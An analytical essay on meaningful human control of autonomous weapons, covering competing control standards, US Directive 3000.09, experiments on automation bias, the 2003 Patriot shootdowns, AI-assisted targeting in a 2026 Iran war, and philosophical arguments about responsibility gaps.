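A loitering munition that homes in on air-defence radars fails the tracking test when it is used over a city. Its commander has a reason to destroy radars that guide missiles at his aircraft, but he also has reasons to spare a radar in the courtyard of an occupied apartment block, or one whose crew has surrendered. The munition cannot distinguish these cases because it responds only to the radar signal, which is the same in all of them.

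The result is less clear over an empty desert. The munition does what its commander has reason to want, but only because nothing in the desert gives him a reason to want anything else. On a strict reading it still fails, because it would have dived even if there had been a school beside the radar. On a looser reading, the system as a whole passes if the officers launch only over places they know to be empty and cancel the launch when something changes, because their procedures then respond to the reasons that the munition cannot detect.

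The munition passes the tracing test if the officer who launches it knows which signals it will attack, knows that some civilian radars may resemble them, and accepts that he will be to blame if he sends it to the wrong place. Suppose instead that a contractor's engineer changes the list of signals overnight. The engineer knows the new list but not where the munition will fly, which only the officer knows. The munition then fails the test, because one person must understand both.

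On this account, a person's place in the loop matters only if it affects tracking or tracing. The officer who approves a target every five seconds adds little to tracking, because approvals made that quickly hardly depend on the reasons for or against an attack.

One criticism concerns whose reasons the system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" can mean the considerations that actually motivate people or those that ought to. A drone that perfectly obeys a commander who wants to massacre villagers tracks his actual motives, so it could be under meaningful human control in the first sense but not in the second, which Veluwenkamp prefers. But denying that a weapon is under meaningful control when it does exactly what its commander orders departs from the ordinary sense of the word. It seems clearer to treat the drone as controlled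 and the massacre as a crime. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, accept that several people's reasons may be relevant, from an operator's immediate intention to policymakers' long-term aims, and arrange them by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. This clarifies the options, but designers still have to choose whose reasons the system should track.

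Critics also doubt that anyone can test for tracking, because it concerns what a weapon would do in situations that have not arisen. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Aizenberg and colleagues, 2022) tries to turn the theory into properties that engineers can work on. For example, designers should specify the morally significant situations in which a system may operate, and the people responsible for it should have the ability and authority to control it. The second property addresses a weakness in the tracing condition, which requires understanding but no power to act. An engineer who understood the weapon but left the company years ago might satisfy the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it. The condition is therefore more useful for finding whom to blame than for showing that anyone could limit or stop the weapon.

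### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

In 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC published a more practical account. Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, begin with what the user of an autonomous weapon does not know: exactly what it will strike, where and when. Control then consists in keeping this uncertainty small enough for a person to make the legal and ethical judgements before launch. They describe three kinds of measure, which armies should combine according to the situation:

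- *Limits on the weapon* restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, or make the weapon shut down if something fails.
- *Limits on the environment* keep civilians and civilian objects away, for instance with warnings, barriers or exclusion zones.
- *Human-machine interaction* lets trained people supervise the weapon and intervene.

The howitzer-hunting munition shows what the limits on the weapon do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of the area every hour, and that in tests the software mistook 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for a howitzer. The expected number of civilian vehicles is

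*n* = traffic × area × time = 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2.

If *e* is the error rate, the chance that the software would mistake at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

The commander can now relax one limit at a time.

| Change | Civilian vehicles expected | Chance of at least one mistake | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: howitzers, 4 km², 30 minutes | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Duration: 6 hours | 24 | 21% | 1 |
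| Area: 100 km² | 50 | 39% | 1 |
| Targets: any military vehicle, with an error rate of 10% | 2 | 19% | 1 |
| Number of attacks: 8 | 2 | 2% | 8 |
| Duration and area together | 600 | over 99% | 1 |

These percentages somewhat overstate the danger, because the munition might hit a real howitzer before it encounters a vehicle it would mistake for one. But they show that the effects of area and time multiply, so two limits that each seem slightly loose can be very loose in combination.

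The arithmetic also assumes that the traffic and the error rate stay the same, and relaxing the limits makes that less likely. The scouts' observations are a good guide to the next half hour, but six hours later the howitzers may have left and people may be driving home from work. In an area of 100 square kilometres, the munition will cross villages that the scouts never saw, so the commander does not know the traffic there. If the target list includes any military vehicle, it covers lorries, which look much more like civilian vehicles than howitzers do.

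In this model, allowing eight attacks does not change the chance of a mistake but raises the number of possible wrong strikes from one to eight. The first explosion may also bring ambulances and neighbours, so later attacks take place in surroundings the commander did not assess. Mistakes may also come in groups, because if snow makes tractors look like howitzers, it does so for every tractor in the area.

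Closing the road reduces traffic. A video link lets an operator reject a mistaken target, but jamming can cut the link, and experiments with supervisors cast doubt on how often operators would notice the mistake. None of these measures helps if the software correctly identifies a howitzer but a family is sheltering beside it, so the commander has to judge before launch how likely that is.

This account is the easiest to turn into rules, because an inspector can read a time limit in a launch order. The UN draft of November 2024 already mentioned limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and Article 36 counted these among the core elements of meaningful control. But the list of measures sets no thresholds, such as whether a 21% chance of a mistake is acceptable, and the answer should depend on what the howitzers are doing. The limits also have to work in practice. A munition that relies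 on satellite navigation to stay inside its area may leave it when someone jams the signal.

### The American standard

The United States uses its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise these levels of judgment. The phrase dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Scharre (2023), in notes on the revised directive, stressed that the department had kept the phrase unchanged and that it was central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify the phrase.

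The American wording is deliberately vague. Just Security notes that, in a 2016 statement, the US mission to the UN said the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. The choice of "judgment" over "control" also matters, because people can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further influence on the weapon. US allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents the American wording alongside Britain's and NATO's. Britain's 2022 wording is "context-appropriate human involvement".

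The rest of the directive is more specific than its famous phrase. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or request further input from an operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

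Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. This partly closes a gap for software updates in the treaty duty to review "new" weapons. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

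No category of autonomous weapon is ruled out, and there is no maximum area or duration. A munition that searches for and attacks howitzers across 100 square kilometres for six hours could comply if the commander intended it to do so and the officials approved it.

Semi-autonomous weapons avoid the senior review, so the boundary of that category matters a great deal. It covers weapons that engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, a weapon that the army classed as semi-autonomous is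 choosing its own targets.

The 2023 version of the directive still seems to be current. The department did not publicly revise it in 2025, and the update the White House ordered in June 2026 has not appeared. Once the new text is out, the department must review it every year. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried about the update, since he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he said Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

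According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text in June that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text adds that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. It would also require records of how the weapon selected its targets. It largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill whose stated purposes include "maximizing autonomy". Read literally, the requirement for manual control would exclude a munition with no radio, however small its area. NOTUS reports that the text does not spell out what human judgement would look like. That is fair, because the text lists what the equipment must allow people to do but does not settle how much they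 must know or how long they must have to think. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

Another proposal, in the House committee's version of the defence bill, would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The proposals respond to a real change in targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Rules that apply only to the munition would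 not help an officer who is given a list of coordinates chosen with AI.

It is unclear how well the department follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and those on four reported requirements that did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But a standard that lets the department decide what is "appropriate" depends on the department's own checks.

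### What each standard would allow

Applying each standard to the same three cases shows the differences most clearly. Some of the results are debatable, especially where a standard has no thresholds.

| Standard | Officer approves coordinates every five seconds | Howitzer-hunter with no radio: 4 km², 30 minutes | The same munition: 100 km², 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
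| Article 36 | Forbidden: too little information | Doubtful: nobody can intervene | Forbidden |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Forbidden: the decisions are not informed | Allowed, with testing and training | Probably forbidden: the crew cannot ensure that attacks are lawful |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably forbidden: approvals barely respond to reasons | Allowed if the crew understands the munition and knows the area | Forbidden: it will meet situations to which it cannot respond |
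| SIPRI and the ICRC | Needs more time and information | Acceptable if civilians are very unlikely to be there | Needs tighter limits |
| Directive 3000.09 | Possibly allowed, without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if senior officials approve |

The loop standard gives the strangest results, because it allows the officer to act while knowing almost nothing but forbids the crew from acting even though they can foresee most of what may happen.

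### Whether more control can cost lives

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, disputes the assumption behind all these standards that human control protects people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010), he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is certain, even if waiting means losing the robot. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

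Arkin supports the comparison with evidence about soldiers. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical service, about a tenth reported mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. People under stress also tend to see what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

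Arkin's proposed remedy is an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack after the robot chooses a target and before it fires. It blocks any attack that would break rules its programmers have derived from the laws of war. Arkin wants armies to use these robots for narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, rather than to replace soldiers wholesale. He supports a moratorium until robots can do these tasks at least as well as humans.

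The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in parts of the high seas. They also think commanders can make much of the proportionality judgement in advance, by setting how much civilian harm the weapon may risk for a given type of target. And because the duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon, a commander might be obliged to use an autonomous one if it offered a similar military advantage and would harm fewer civilians, an option that a ban would remove.

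A rule that requires a person to approve every engagement is hardest to justify for missile defence. If a ship's gun had to wait for a sailor to approve each shot, missiles would get through and kill the crew. Shooting at a missile over open water also endangers few civilians.

The argument is much weaker as a case against human control in general. Arkin's evidence shows that people behave badly, but not that any machine behaves better in the same places. Early critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that robots could not reliably recognise a civilian. That reply is less convincing now that recognition software has improved, but recognising a target is not enough to judge whether attacking it would cause excessive civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher's answer, that the commander sets the values beforehand, works only if the commander can foresee the situations the weapon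 will meet, which is a reason to limit where and for how long the weapon operates and what it can target.

Armies could also have most of Arkin's benefits without giving up human decisions. An ethical governor could be installed on a weapon that a soldier fires, and block the shot if it detects a school. An attack would then go ahead only if the soldier chose to fire and the software did not block it. This would have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the machine had the better information. It would not help where the person is too slow or the communications link is down, so Arkin's case for autonomy still stands for missile defence and for some jammed drones.

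A lower error rate per strike does not guarantee fewer deaths, because the number of strikes may increase. Suppose crews hit the wrong target in 4 of 100 strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 2 of 100. If the autonomous weapon is so cheap and needs so few people that the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, it hits 6 wrong targets instead of 4. More strikes might also end a war sooner, so total deaths could rise or fall.

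Human Rights Watch objects that removing emotion removes mercy as well as rage, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on people they have been ordered to kill. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur who reported on these weapons in 2013, argued that however well they perform, a person's death should follow from another human being's deliberation, and that leaving the decision to a machine violates human dignity. This objection applies most clearly to weapons that target people, and much less to a gun that shoots down missiles. Civilians might disagree with it, since anyone who accepts it without exception must prefer a human decision even when more civilians will die as a result.

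## Whether human supervisors exercise the control they are given

Most standards of human control concern what people can do, such as approve a target or call off a weapon. But people who could stop a wrong attack may still let it go ahead because they trust the machine more than their own judgment. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how often this happens, and the wars in Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 provide real cases.

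### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a lorry. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this kind of error when they shot down the airliner.

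Following a machine's advice is not in itself a bias. If software identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and an operator only 70%, the operator should usually defer to the software, and will then sometimes approve a mistake. A good experiment has to separate sensible reliance from excessive reliance, which is difficult.

### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly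 tested or still in testing, and randomly made its advice right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

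These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept advice from any source. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is easily swayed than of who trusts machines too much.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, avoided part of this problem by using a robot whose advice was random. Before the task, the experimenters showed participants pictures of children and of damage from drone strikes so that they would take it seriously, and the robot told them that it could make mistakes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then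 saw one of the photographs again without its symbol. They said which symbol they remembered, heard whether the robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
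| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its assessments in a text box. An ordinary software panel might therefore have a similar influence.

People who gave in to the robot had been less sure of their first answer, rating their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. Participants could not check the robot's opinion once the photographs had gone, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that researchers should repeat such work with trained people.

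### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the nine-country sample who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. They estimate that the cadets followed the AI 8.3% of the time when it was wrong and the civilians 18.2%, and that these errors made up 3.9% and 9.0% of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

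The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were a selected group, and they took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The number of rounds used to calculate it matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

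A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found no automation bias. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than from human officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says that scholars have repeated, without testing it, the assumption that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations, but also that *Black Box Warfare* is a single study with clear limitations.

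Comparing software with officers does not show how often people catch the software's mistakes. If, for example, participants approved 70% of the bad targets proposed by officers and 60% of those proposed by software, they would count as averse to the software but would still approve most of its bad targets.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers' and civilians' lives to sacrifice. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the cadets then received the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma has no agreed right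 answer, so these changes are evidence of influence, not of error. Some cadets might also have changed their answers simply because they were asked again, and the study could not rule this out because every group received advice.

In experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted what they had seen for themselves. Together, the experiments suggest that people resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it, but poorly when they are unsure and cannot check it. If so, a supervisor's access to independent information matters at least as much as their authority to refuse.

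### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the sky while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the software had classified one fighter as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

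Patriot crews were supposed to supervise the system, but the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained them to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, when a crew has no time to study each object. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

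In Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. When real threats are so rare, a large share of even very accurate software's alarms can be false. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern allied aircraft. A crew could correctly believe that the software was right about 99.99% of flights and still be wrong to trust its alarms.

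The Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. CBS News reports that the Patriot had already often targeted friendly planes in tests during the 1990s.

Automation bias was one of several causes. The equipment that lets aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, and some batteries had weak communication links even to their own headquarters. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. It judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine enemy missiles did any damage. Even so, it recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

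### AI targeting in the Iran war

The Patriot attacked objects that its own software had classified. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raises a different problem, because its best-known AI system is decision-support software and a human formally decides on each strike. This software, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, US commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

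On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) notes that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September.

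The deaths and the type of missile are fairly well established, but the reasons for the strike are less so. Most public information about them comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon has not published a finding that AI was to blame, and AI was only one of the causes the officials gave, so the headline "Pentagon Blames AI" goes too far.

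The role of the software is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since the system is supposed to work that way, but we still do not know whether that person examined the target or just approved it.

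The Pentagon has not released the evidence that could settle this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late November, so outsiders do not know how long anyone looked at the target or what they saw on the screen.

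The strike may not be a case of automation bias. If the satellite image was out of date, a careful reviewer who distrusted the software could have studied the image for an hour and still approved the strike.

### How much time reviewers have

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Responsible Statecraft argues that human beings cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. Whether that is true depends on how many of them there are. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average time available for each target is

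*t* = 86,400 × reviewers ÷ 1,000.

| Reviewers working at any moment | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Nobody has published the number of reviewers, so we cannot calculate whether the checks were inadequate. But if a proper check takes two hours, an army needs about 83 reviewers working at all times, or about 250 people in three shifts. That conflicts with one of the software's main attractions, which is that it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier use by an American corps, Maven let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

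The average review time also doesn't show how the work is divided or when targets arrive. Ten analysts may have 14 minutes per target, but if one commander has to approve every strike, that commander has 86 seconds for each, even working without sleep. If 600 of the 1,000 targets arrive within six hours, ten reviewers have six minutes for each of those.

The average can also make the checks look worse than they were. Planners may have studied fixed targets such as bases months before the war and needed only a quick confirmation on the day of the attack. But the older the study, the more likely that something has changed on the ground, and a quick confirmation would probably miss it.

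Reviewers can also check only the information they are given. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that AI can narrow a commander's choices before the commander knows there was a choice. If software forwards 50 targets but discards the information that one has become a clinic, reviewers could spend an hour on each target without finding out.

Similar arguments surround Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Journalists reported that it flagged about 37,000 people with an error rate of 10%, and that officers often approved its targets in under 20 seconds, according to CIGI's *AI at War*. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and officers could not have identified most of them in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, citing later reporting by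 The Washington Post. On that account, the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

Speed would still raise concerns even if human review were perfect. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies have never had to attack every lawful target, and they have often lacked the capacity to do so. Software that removes this limit could greatly increase the destruction even if every target were correctly identified.

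### From the laboratory to war

The experiments differ from war in ways that could make real supervisors either more or less careful. Real deaths may make people more cautious than simulated ones. Even in the simulation, Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their minds when they had judged the people in the picture to be civilians than when they had judged them to be enemies.

Other differences suggest that automation bias would be stronger in war. The robot in Holbrook's experiments was no more accurate than chance, and the advisers in the aircraft task were often wrong. Military software may be right for weeks at a time, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently very accurate. Participants in both tasks also gave their own answer before receiving advice, whereas a targeting system usually shows its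 recommendation first. Neither task measured errors of omission, such as missing a target that the software never flagged.

Career concerns can also discourage commanders from overruling the software. The Modern War Institute argues that a commander who overrules it and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed it can say that they used the best tool available. No survey experiment reproduces that pressure. Fatigue is another problem. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of detecting undersea threats with automatic cues, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

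The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often officers will approve a wrong target. But the evidence is good enough to show that human approval is sometimes an independent check and sometimes a rubber stamp.

### What might help

Some evidence supports training. The West Point results are encouraging, and training changed how Patriot crews behaved, though it taught them to trust the software too much. The content of training matters more than the number of hours. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed, so a short introductory course might even do harm. That result is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test a course before relying on it. Useful training would include practice with software that fails in realistic ways, so that crews learn when to doubt it.

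The evidence on interface design is mixed. Giving Israeli personnel more information made them as willing to accept intelligence from the software as from an officer, and explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, according to the study's abstract. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the software is right. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they prompt people to verify the output themselves.

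Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. This reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a task very different from targeting. In Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants committed to an answer first and still changed it in most cases where the advice differed, so deciding first is not enough when people are unsure.

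A minimum review time would prevent reviewers from giving approvals every few seconds, but none of these studies tested one. Participants in the aircraft task changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but this did not help because the symbol was gone. Extra time helps only if reviewers can use it to find something out, for example by ordering a new image.

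None of these experiments tested a second reviewer either, but the benefit would depend on whether the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each misses 20% of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both rely on the same outdated photograph, the second may miss everything the first missed, leaving the figure at 20%. The second reviewer should also decide before hearing the first one's opinion, because human advice swayed people about as much as AI advice in several of these experiments.

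The Yeshiva World reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. As with human reviewers, the new checks could catch a mistake like the one at the school if they compare each target with recent images or other fresh sources. If they draw on the old database, they will probably confirm its errors.

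## Whether autonomous weapons leave no one to blame

An officer who approves a wrong target after a glance at the screen may deserve blame, and so may whoever gave the officer so little time. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the individual target. If it kills the wrong people even though everyone who built and launched it took reasonable care, there may be a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Some philosophers think this is reason enough not to use such weapons.

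### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes the problem for learning machines in general. He starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves that way. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is.

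Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, but the rover's choice depended on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible for something they could neither predict nor control. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

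The example leaves out an earlier decision. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors, as Matthias stresses, but people choose where it makes them. An army can train a weapon's software on a test range and stop the learning before launch. This makes the weapon more predictable, but not fully predictable, because engineers cannot tell from a neural network how it will respond to every scene. An army that lets a weapon keep learning in a town has accepted that some of the weapon's errors may kill people.

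### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has made no mistake about who they are. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge here. The argument runs roughly as follows:

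1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. Nobody else could be responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

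Sparrow does not state premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Sparrow means more by "autonomous" than the UN draft does. The aircraft in his example acts on something like its own desires, beliefs and values, and can revise them. He accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who ordered the fire is responsible when shells land in the wrong place. A munition that mistakes a bus for a lorry meets the UN definition because it selects its own target. But it has no aims of its own, so Sparrow's argument does not cover it. Extending the argument to such weapons requires Matthias's more modest point that nobody could predict or control what the machine did.

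### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were careless. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, though, he thinks the responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. He compares blaming the programmers of a weapon that learns and makes its own choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

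*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a critical survey of the debate, separates easy cases from hard ones. An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians is an easy case. In the hard cases, no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Premise 2 is plausible for the hard cases, but they may be rarer than they seem, because engineers now make some of the decisions soldiers used to make. An engineer who adds fuel tanks to a weapon's target list has made a targeting decision. If that decision was reckless, the engineer can be to blame even without knowing which tank the weapon will hit.

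Sparrow compares a commander who uses autonomous weapons to one who sends child soldiers into battle. Children make real choices, so their commander does not fully control them, but they understand too little to bear full responsibility themselves. Sparrow thinks commanders will also lack full control over autonomous weapons, and that the weapons will be unable to bear full responsibility.

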